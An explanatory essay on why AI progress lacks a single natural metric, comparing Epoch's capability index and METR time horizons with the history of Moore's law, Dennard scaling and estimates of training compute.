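# Why AI Progress Has No Single Natural Metric

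## What would count as a law of AI progress?

In ordinary speech, progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that this year's systems can do things last year's could not. To measure how fast that happens, researchers need a number and a date for each system. Several organisations publish such numbers, and forecasters extend the trends to estimate when AI might be able to do a given kind of work. But the organisations measure different things, and their trends have different shapes.

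Two well-known charts of AI progress over the same years have different shapes. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, plots each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). This line gets steeper over time. The last value is uncertain, since METR's confidence interval runs from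 5 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above GPT-5's 3 hours.

How fast AI appears to be improving depends on which metric is on the vertical axis. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by five points, from 150 to 155, while METR's time horizon grew fourfold. When METR added a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, alarmed posts spread on social media. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, a broader measure. Some of the difference comes from the tests, since METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the rest comes from how each organisation turns test results into a number.

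### Models, training and tests

Most of the systems on both charts are language models, which are programs that take a text and assign a probability to every possible next token. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text.

What the program predicts depends on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers that are set during training. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later in training, the developer rewards answers that a checker marks as right. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Training and inference both require arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single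 additions or multiplications of two numbers.

Inference matters to measurement because a model can use more or less of it on the same question. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, write out their working at length before they answer. Epoch AI's chart shows progress of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the best scores on it rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, with human experts at about 90%. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates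 them. On longer tasks a model also needs tools, memory and instructions, and testers call the software that supplies them the harness.

### Technology laws, inputs and outputs

A technology law is a regularity in which one measured quantity changes at a steady rate over many years, so that people can extrapolate it. The best-known case is Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of components on a chip. A technology law is weaker than a law of physics because it describes a pattern in past data that may not continue.

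Most such laws describe a quantity that grows by the same factor over equal periods of time. If a quantity doubles every T months, after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T), so small differences in T soon matter. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives a doubling time for METR's time horizon of roughly seven months over the longer record and three to four months for recent models. Starting from one hour, the horizon would reach about 11 hours after two years if it doubled every seven months, and 64 hours if it doubled every four.

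Sarma and colleagues judge that this kind of extrapolation has worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields, citing Moore's law as an example. But they say it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They also describe a problem specific to AI: nobody knows exactly how the things researchers can measure relate to general intelligence, which many forecasters want to predict.

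That difficulty is easier to see if we separate inputs from outputs. Inputs are what goes into making AI, such as computation, data, money and researchers' time, and outputs are what the AI can then do. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. This is a steady trend in an input. Inputs are attractive to regulators because outsiders can observe them comparatively well, but the review calls thresholds based on them crude. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and get models of different ability, developers can arrange their work to stay under a threshold, and they often keep the figures private.

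Outputs also come in stages. A capability may exist inside a laboratory before it appears in a product, and the product may be on sale for years before it has a visible effect on productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right because they are predicting different things.

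### What the numbers on a scale allow

A forecast based on a law of AI progress requires arithmetic on measurements, and some measurements allow more kinds of arithmetic than others. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show which runner beat which, but not by how much. Any renumbering that keeps the order carries the same information.

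An interval scale adds equal steps to an ordering, so differences can be compared. The rise from 20 to 30 °C is half the rise from 100 to 120 °C, and it is still half in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is set by convention at the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, so their ratio is no longer two.

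A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so 20 kelvin is twice 10 kelvin. Length, duration and money also have true zeros. Only the unit is arbitrary, and changing it from metres to feet doesn't change any ratios.

The common words for the pace of AI progress all require more than a ranking of models. Suppose four models come out a year apart, each better than the one before. If that is all anyone knows, each column below is an equally good way to number them.

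| Model | Numbering A | Numbering B | Numbering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Shape of the chart | straight line | exponential | flattening |

Progress is accelerating if the gain in one year is larger than the gain in the year before. Comparing gains requires equal steps, and so at least an interval scale. Doubling also requires a true zero. If we add 100 to every number in column B, the series becomes 101, 102, 104, 108. The gaps still grow, so the series still accelerates, but it no longer doubles. It is also no longer exponential in the usual sense of growing by a constant percentage. A law that adds a fixed amount each year can therefore rest on an interval scale, but a law that multiplies by a fixed factor, like Moore's, requires a ratio scale.

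Epoch AI sets the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the index.

A measurement can also be on a ratio scale when the ability it is meant to measure is not. Benchmark scores have a true zero, the essay points out, and 20% is twice 10%, but getting six questions out of ten on a maths test rather than four does not make someone 50% better at maths. Sprinting is different. Someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast, because the time is nearly the same thing as the ability, whereas a maths test only samples the ability.

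Time horizons raise this question sharply because working time is indisputably a ratio scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains in human time.

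### The logistic curve and log-odds

A test score cannot pass 100%, so progress in percentage points must slow down near the top even if the models keep improving as before. Several measures of AI deal with this ceiling by converting each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

The logistic curve converts log-odds back into a chance of success. If x is the log-odds, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the odds by e, whatever the starting point.

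| Log-odds | Odds of success | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 3 points |

The steps in the first column are equal and the gains in the last column shrink. Applied to MMLU, the rise from 44% to 86% comes to about 2.1 units of log-odds. A further rise from 86% to 98% would also come to about 2.1 units, though it adds 12 percentage points where the first added 42. (The sum leaves out lucky guesses, which on a four-option exam bring even random answers to about 25%.)

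In most applications, x is a model's ability minus a task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time, and its chance of success rises along the curve as its ability increases. A statistician can therefore estimate each model's ability from the models' right and wrong answers. But the scale's equal steps come from the curve, which is an assumption, and other S-shaped curves would space the same models somewhat differently.

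Both opening charts use this method, and the essay on y-axes gives the two formulas side by side. Epoch AI plots ability directly as a number. METR defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so ability is also the logarithm of a time. METR converts this back to minutes or hours for reporting. An equal step in ability therefore adds a fixed number of points on Epoch AI's chart and multiplies the time by a fixed factor on METR's.

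Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits its trend lines to the index directly, but to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On that scale the horizon, like the index, is close to a straight line. The choice of axis also changes what counts as acceleration. In plain hours, any steady doubling counts, because each doubling adds more hours than the last. On a logarithmic axis, steady doubling is a straight line, so the trend accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks.

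### The candidate quantities

A forecaster looking for a law of AI progress can choose from seven main quantities. Composite indices such as the ECI, which combine results from several tests, are an eighth.

- Training compute: the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.
- Effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts at around sixfold a year.
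- Prediction loss: a model's average error when it predicts the next token.
- Benchmark scores: the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right.
- Elo ratings: numbers, borrowed from chess, that turn wins and losses between models into a chance of winning.
- Task horizons: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
- Economic value: the money that customers pay for AI, or the extra output that it yields.

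## Why did transistor count work for chips?

People who want a law of AI progress usually have Moore's law in mind. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, published the observation behind it in 1965. He did not simply count the transistors on the newest chips, and in 1975 he changed both what he measured and the growth rate he projected.

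### What Moore plotted

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a whole electronic circuit on one small piece of silicon. Its components are transistors, which act as electrical switches in digital chips, and simpler parts such as resistors and capacitors. In 1965 many engineers still bought these parts separately and wired them together. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that circuits on a single chip would soon be much cheaper.

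Moore's argument was based on the cost of each component. A simple chip costs about the same to make whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. But more components also mean more chances of a defect, so a smaller share of chips work. Past some number of components, the cost of the defective chips exceeds the saving. Better manufacturing raises the number at which each component is cheapest. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he put the 1962 figure at about ten.

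Moore's original law was that the number of components on a chip at this point of lowest cost per component was doubling roughly every year. His line started with a single transistor in 1959. Sixteen yearly doublings from one make 65,536, so he forecast 65,000 components by 1975. The line ran through only five points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the history of his article.

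Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) plotted the most complex chips on sale instead of those with the lowest cost per component. It also split the growth since 1959 into three sources.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
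| All three multiplied | about 64,000 | 16 |

Clever design had increased the number of components on a chip mostly by reducing the wasted space between them. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so Moore thought clever design could increase the number by at most another factor of four. He expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Growth in transistor counts slowed immediately. Moore wrote in 1995 that he should have trusted his own calculation, because the trend after 1975 closely followed what larger chips and finer lines implied. Larger chips and finer lines together gave 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. He had predicted a later slowdown because he knew of new Intel memory chips that would keep growth on the old curve, but Intel never brought them to market.

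Moore's figures for the last data point, a 1975 memory chip, are inconsistent. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) notes that the chip held 16,384 bits and that Moore's chart placed it near 32,000 components, while his calculation used about 64,000. In 1995 Moore gave 32,000 for this chip. With that figure, cleverness contributed a factor of about 50 rather than 100. The correction doesn't affect the forecast, which depended on the other two sources.

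### The five tests

Transistor count had five properties that made it a good quantity to extrapolate. An AI metric needs the same properties to serve that purpose.

- Fixed unit: the thing counted stays the same over the years, and different people who count it get the same number.
- Meaningful ratios: "twice as much" states a fact, so the quantity is on a ratio scale.
- Long range: the quantity can grow by many factors of ten before it reaches a ceiling.
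- Link to use: more of the quantity reliably brings something that people want.
- Hard to game: a producer cannot raise the number without doing the work it stands for.

Transistors are close to a fixed unit. A modern transistor is far smaller than one from 1960, but it is still a switch, and anyone with the chip's design can count the transistors. People still have to agree on what to count and which date to use. A memory chip with 16,384 transistors also has about as many capacitors, so counting all components doubles the total. Tuomi points out that 16-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976 but that their sales suggest 1983 as the year of lowest cost. These choices shift the trend line, but the doubling time stays about the same if forecasters stick to one convention.

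Transistor count has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful. It also spans a very wide range. The Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3 had 234 million transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. That is about 28 doublings from the single transistor of 1959. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* reports that the count has doubled every two years for more than half a century.

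A transistor count is also hard to fake, because a company that wants a higher number has to make the transistors. Measures of computer speed were easier to inflate. In 1988 a group of workstation makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to run fair speed tests, and it published its first set of test programs the next year. Manufacturers then tuned their compilers, the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip, to those programs. Tuomi reports that some of the tests came to measure mainly the skill of the compiler writers. SPEC revised the set in 1992, partly for this reason.

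Companies can still raise the transistor count without improving the chip proportionally. Intel's 300 MHz Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million. The extra transistors were cache, a fast memory that holds data close to the processor. Cache makes many programs run faster, but the second Celeron was not two and a half times as good as the first.

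### Why smaller transistors made better chips

Transistor count tracked how useful chips were because, for about thirty years, shrinking transistors improved almost everything that buyers cared about. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. A MOSFET is the kind of transistor in most digital chips. The voltage on one terminal (the gate) controls whether current flows between two others.

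Under their rule, engineers divide every length in the transistor by the same number, κ (kappa), including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. They also divide the voltages by κ and multiply the concentration of added atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, and the other changes follow from that.

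| Quantity | Change | If κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage and current | 1/κ | one fifth |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 1/κ | one fifth |
| Delay per switching step | 1/κ | one fifth |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | one twenty-fifth |
| Area per circuit | 1/κ² | one twenty-fifth |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | unchanged |

The delay is voltage times capacitance divided by current, and each of these falls by a factor of κ, so the delay does too. Each circuit's power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². Its area also falls by κ², so power per unit of area stays the same. With κ = 5, engineers could fit 25 times as many circuits into the same space, each five times faster, without the chip giving off more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors at two scales, with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick, and found that their electrical behaviour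 matched closely after rescaling by five.

Dennard scaling mattered because every working transistor gives off heat, and a chip that packed in more transistors without using less power for each would eventually melt. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore calls it necessary for Moore's law, but not sufficient.

Moore summed up the effect in 1995: "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." Speed and reliability rose while power use and cost fell. He noted that a memory chip with more than four million transistors cost less than a single transistor had in 1960. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that individual processors became about 10,000 times faster in the 1980s and 1990s, without large increases in cost or power. During those decades, a forecast of transistor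 counts was also a rough forecast of these other improvements.

### Planning by the trend

The chip industry planned around the trend. By 1995 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, had a roadmap of the line widths chips would need through 2010, and a later international roadmap served the same purpose. Mollick's (2006) review of the history of Moore's law describes a loop in which the industry turned the law's predictions into production goals, and meeting those goals then seemed to confirm the law. The roadmaps also gave makers of lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, a shared target.

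Tuomi doubts that Moore's law drove progress and treats the idea that it was a self-fulfilling prophecy as something of a myth. He gives more weight to successive new markets for chips, such as calculators, personal computers and the internet. The two accounts are partly compatible, because chipmakers still need customers even when a roadmap coordinates their suppliers. In 1984 and 1985, the industry went through a severe slump despite its technical progress.

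The roadmaps made transistor count easier to forecast, but they also made it a weaker guide to how other metrics will behave. The trend held partly because large companies spent money to keep it going. A metric that nobody plans around may be less steady, even if it measures something just as real.

### Several claims under one name

Transistor count was a less obvious thing to measure than its success can make it seem. Tuomi's main objection is that "Moore's law" never named one thing. Moore himself first described the chips with the lowest cost per component, and later the most complex chips. Other people then used the name for claims that, every 18 months, processing power doubles, the power of whole computers doubles, or the price of computing halves. Moore denied ever saying 18 months. He traced the figure to a colleague at Intel who combined the two-year doubling of transistor count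 with rising clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second.

Tuomi calculates that after forty years, a transistor count that doubles every year would be about 100 million times higher than one that starts at the same level and doubles every three years. He also checked the rates against Intel's processors. The 4004 of 1971 had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, about 1.4 billion fewer than if the count had doubled every 18 months. Growth was also uneven, with a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor, and 54 months across the early Pentium families.

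Tuomi concludes that Moore's law "never was valid", but his own data support a milder conclusion. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 to 42 million in 29 years, which is 14.2 doublings, or one about every 24 or 25 months. That is close to the two years Moore gave in 1975. The two-year version was a good guide to growth over three decades, though a poor one to the transistor count of the next processor. The 18-month version was wrong about transistors on both timescales.

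Claims about processing power have a different problem, because the unit keeps changing. Engineers used to count millions of instructions per second (MIPS), but one instruction may handle a single bit or a thousand. By this measure, Intel's processors doubled in speed about every three years from 1971 into the early 1990s, according to Tuomi. Our World in Data gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the computing capacity of personal computers between 1975 and 2009. The two figures cover different periods and machines, but they also use different measures of capacity, and there is no neutral way to choose between those measures.

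### When speed stopped following the count

In the mid-2000s, chip speed stopped rising in step with transistor count. A chip's power use is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. As long as engineers could lower the voltage with each generation, they could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. By about 2004, they could no longer lower the voltage enough.

Dennard and colleagues had already found one of the causes. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as the gate voltage gets closer to the level that turns the transistor on. The rate of this growth depends on temperature and does not change when the transistor shrinks, so transistors leak more when off each time engineers lower the switching voltage.

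The National Research Council reports that single-processor performance grew about a hundredfold per decade before 2004 but only about twofold per decade afterward, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially. By 2010 processors were about ten times slower than the old trend implied, and the committee expected the gap to reach a factor of 100 by 2020. The committee's chart uses clock speed as a rough substitute for performance. Some processors do more in each step than others, but the slowdown is too large to depend on the exact measure.

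Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Two processors can do twice as much work only if programmers can split the work between them, which is difficult for many programs. Extrapolating transistor counts from 2000 would have correctly predicted the number of transistors but not how fast an ordinary program would run.

Moore's two definitions may also have diverged. The magazine Asterisk reported in 2023 that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, citing figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies. If that is right, the 1965 law about the cheapest components ended more than a decade ago, while the 1975 law about the most complex chips continued.

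### When the names stopped measuring anything

The industry also measured progress by the size of features on the chip. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or "node", took its name from one such size, such as 90, 65, 45 or 32 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Each number is about 0.7 times the one before. Shrinking every length by that factor halves the area of a transistor, so each node fitted twice as many transistors into the same space.

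Node names later stopped matching the dimensions of the chips. *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that the gates on Intel's transistors were 26 nanometres long when the company moved to its 22-nanometre node in 2011. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who leads the international roadmap, says in the article that the number had "absolutely no meaning" by then. EDACafe (2020), a trade site, quotes the roadmap's explanation that companies came to name each node by taking 70% of the previous number. By the roadmap's older definition, half the distance between neighbouring metal lines, the most advanced chips of 2020 belonged to an 18-nanometre generation, though their makers sold them as 5-nanometre.

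So the node name had changed from a real measurement into a label chosen to follow the trend. Some companies moved to a new node name with little or no gain in density, a practice that TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess* criticizes. The node name therefore failed two of the five tests, because it no longer had a fixed unit and companies could change it without improving the chip. Transistor count did not have this problem, because renaming a node does not add transistors to a chip.

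Engineers then had to choose a new metric. In the abstract of *A Density Metric for Semiconductor Technology* (2020), reprinted in EEJournal's *No More Nanometers*, Wong and colleagues call the old length "all but obsolete" and propose measuring the density of logic, memory and the connections between them. Samuel K. Moore's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* gives the values for the leading technology of 2020: 38 million logic transistors, 383 million memory cells and 12,000 connections per square millimetre.

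This proposal uses three numbers instead of one because a processor often waits for data from memory, and packing in more logic does not shorten the wait. If one number doubles and the others stay the same, how much the technology has improved depends on how much weight someone gives each number. Even for chips, which have clear physical units, a single metric worked only while one kind of improvement came with the others.

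### What economists measured instead

Economists wanted to know how much more computing people got for their money, but they couldn't learn that from transistor counts or shop prices. The median price of a desktop computer in the United States was about the same in 1999 as in 1978, but the 1999 machine could do far more.

One method tracks the price of the same computer model from year to year. Another, the hedonic price index, estimates what buyers pay for each feature. If a computer with a 100 MHz processor costs $500 more than an otherwise similar one with a 60 MHz processor, the extra speed is worth about $500 to buyers. With data on enough computers, a statistician can estimate separate prices for speed, memory and storage, and work out how much of a year's price change reflects better machines. Chow applied this approach to mainframe computers in 1967 and found that quality-adjusted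 prices had fallen about 21% a year in the early 1960s. The United States has used such adjustments in its national accounts since 1987.

Tuomi collects estimates by Berndt and colleagues and by Pakes of how fast personal computer prices fell. The table adds the time a price takes to halve at each rate.

| Estimate | Period | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues | 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
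| Berndt and colleagues | 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |
| Pakes | 1995–2000 | 17% | 45 months |

These halving times are shorter than Tuomi's. A price that falls 41% a year halves in about 16 months, but he converts that fall into a halving every 24 months and concludes that prices never kept up the popular 18-month pace. By the 41% estimate, the popular claim was true in the late 1990s, though not before.

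Pakes's estimate for nearly the same years gives a pace almost three times slower. The machines were the same, so the gap comes from how the economists valued the features. Memory is worth something different in a laptop, where it drains the battery, than in a desktop. Hedonic indexes also cannot capture a new kind of use. Computers became much more valuable to people when they could first be connected to the internet, but an index built on processor speed and memory would not have included that gain.

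New software can also slow a computer down by more than a faster processor speeds it up. Moore remarked in the 1990s that many tasks took longer on his new 196 MHz Pentium with Windows 95 than on his older 60 MHz machine with Windows 3.1.

Transistor count was a good variable for forecasting chips, but it never measured how useful computers were. Moore could predict it because it had a fixed unit and depended on physical processes he could study one at a time. Usefulness depended on software, other people's inventions and what buyers wanted, and economists with good data still disagreed about it by a factor of three. A forecaster who asks for the transistor count of AI may want a quantity that rises steadily or a measure of what AI can do for people. Moore's law provided only the first, though for about thirty years Dennard scaling made the two look the same.

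## Can computing power serve as the measure?

Training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the closest thing AI has to a transistor count. Each operation is a real event on a chip. The count has a true zero, so a developer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP has done ten times as much arithmetic as one who uses 10²⁵. Only the supply of chips, electricity and money limits how high the count can go.

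### The record since 2010

Training compute also has a long record. An early entry in Epoch AI's table of models since 2010 is an image-recognition network from the University of Montreal, which took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 40 doublings in fifteen years, whereas transistor counts took nearly half a century to double 28 times.

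The growth rate depends somewhat on which models go into the trend. Epoch AI fitted several versions to data up to May 2024.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x |
| Ten largest at each date | from 2010 | 5.3x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | from 2018 | 4.2x |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | from 2018 | 3.3x |
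| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x |

The figure of 9.5 is high because language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around 2020. The two AlphaGo systems played the board game Go, and most of their compute went into simulated games. They used so much more compute than other systems of the time that including them makes later growth look slower. Epoch AI summed up the evidence as growth by a factor of four to five a year. Its newer *Trends in AI* page gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

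A technology law should also be useful for prediction, and Epoch AI tested this one on GPT-4. It started from GPT-3, released in May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, fourfold annual growth would give 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold growth 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. This is an easy test, since the growth rates come from data that include GPT-4. With only the data from before GPT-3, the institute would have used rates between threefold and sevenfold a year, which put GPT-4 between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵. That range is wide, but the estimate for GPT-4 falls in the middle of it.

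The European Union's AI Act also uses computing power as a measure, applying stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed models above that threshold and found 33.

### How outsiders estimate it

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. Epoch AI has to estimate it for the rest, and explains how in *Estimation*, part of the guide to its database.

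The institute prefers to count the operations directly. To process one token, a model does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

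Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion training tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in this calculation.

If the size of the model or its training data is unknown, the estimate can start from the hardware. OpenAI said that it trained the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, because chips wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%:

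2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50%, so the assumed rate alone could change an estimate of training compute by a factor of 1.7. Developers seldom report the real figure. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into its causes, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

The unit is also not entirely fixed. Epoch AI counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 32-bit operation is more precise and takes a chip longer. Counting a processor's instructions per second has a similar problem, but here the effect is small compared with trillionfold growth.

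For many commercial models, the developer publishes neither the size nor the hardware, so Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training compute, using models with known compute. It then finds the compute on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

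Estimates of training compute inferred from benchmark scores can't be used to test whether more compute makes better models, because they assume that it does. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that researchers can exclude them from such analyses. The method also fails for reasoning models, which score higher partly because they do more computation when they answer. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it thinks all three probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training.

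Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to each entry. A "confident" figure should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Errors of this size have little effect on a trend that covers twelve orders of magnitude, but they can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵ anyway, because it outperforms an older model that used that much. Another 22 models are probably under the threshold, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that they are over it.

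The public record is thinnest for the newest models. Epoch AI's list of 33 stops at models from 2025, and its September 2026 summary still names Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run of July 2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no disclosed figure exists to check this. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, uses chip memory and data-centre capacity to estimate about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic. That is about half the trend figure, a difference well within the error of such guesses. Secrecy also distorts counts of large models. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but it can count only those whose compute it can estimate. If it counts fewer, either developers are training fewer large models or they are disclosing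 less.

### GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A larger problem, which better disclosure would not solve, is that a model can improve while its training compute falls. OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT on about 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely broke the pattern. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

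Developers train models in two stages, pre-training on text and then post-training, which relies increasingly on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the first reasoning models, they learned how to benefit from much more post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training by about ten times and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer who once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is rough and varies with the benchmark.

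OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that this would have taken more experiments, specially prepared training data and time than the company had, with Anthropic's models ahead at coding. So OpenAI used a smaller model and pushed post-training as far as it could.

Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper scored GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on an earlier version of Epoch's capability index, which used different units. The best score on that scale was rising by about 0.55 a year. By this measure, GPT-5 was about a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 took more compute to train.

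GPT-5 is the clearest case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs, meanwhile, were growing fivefold a year, a rate that would compound to about 56-fold over that period. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best, so a chart of the largest training runs no longer showed the progress of the best models.

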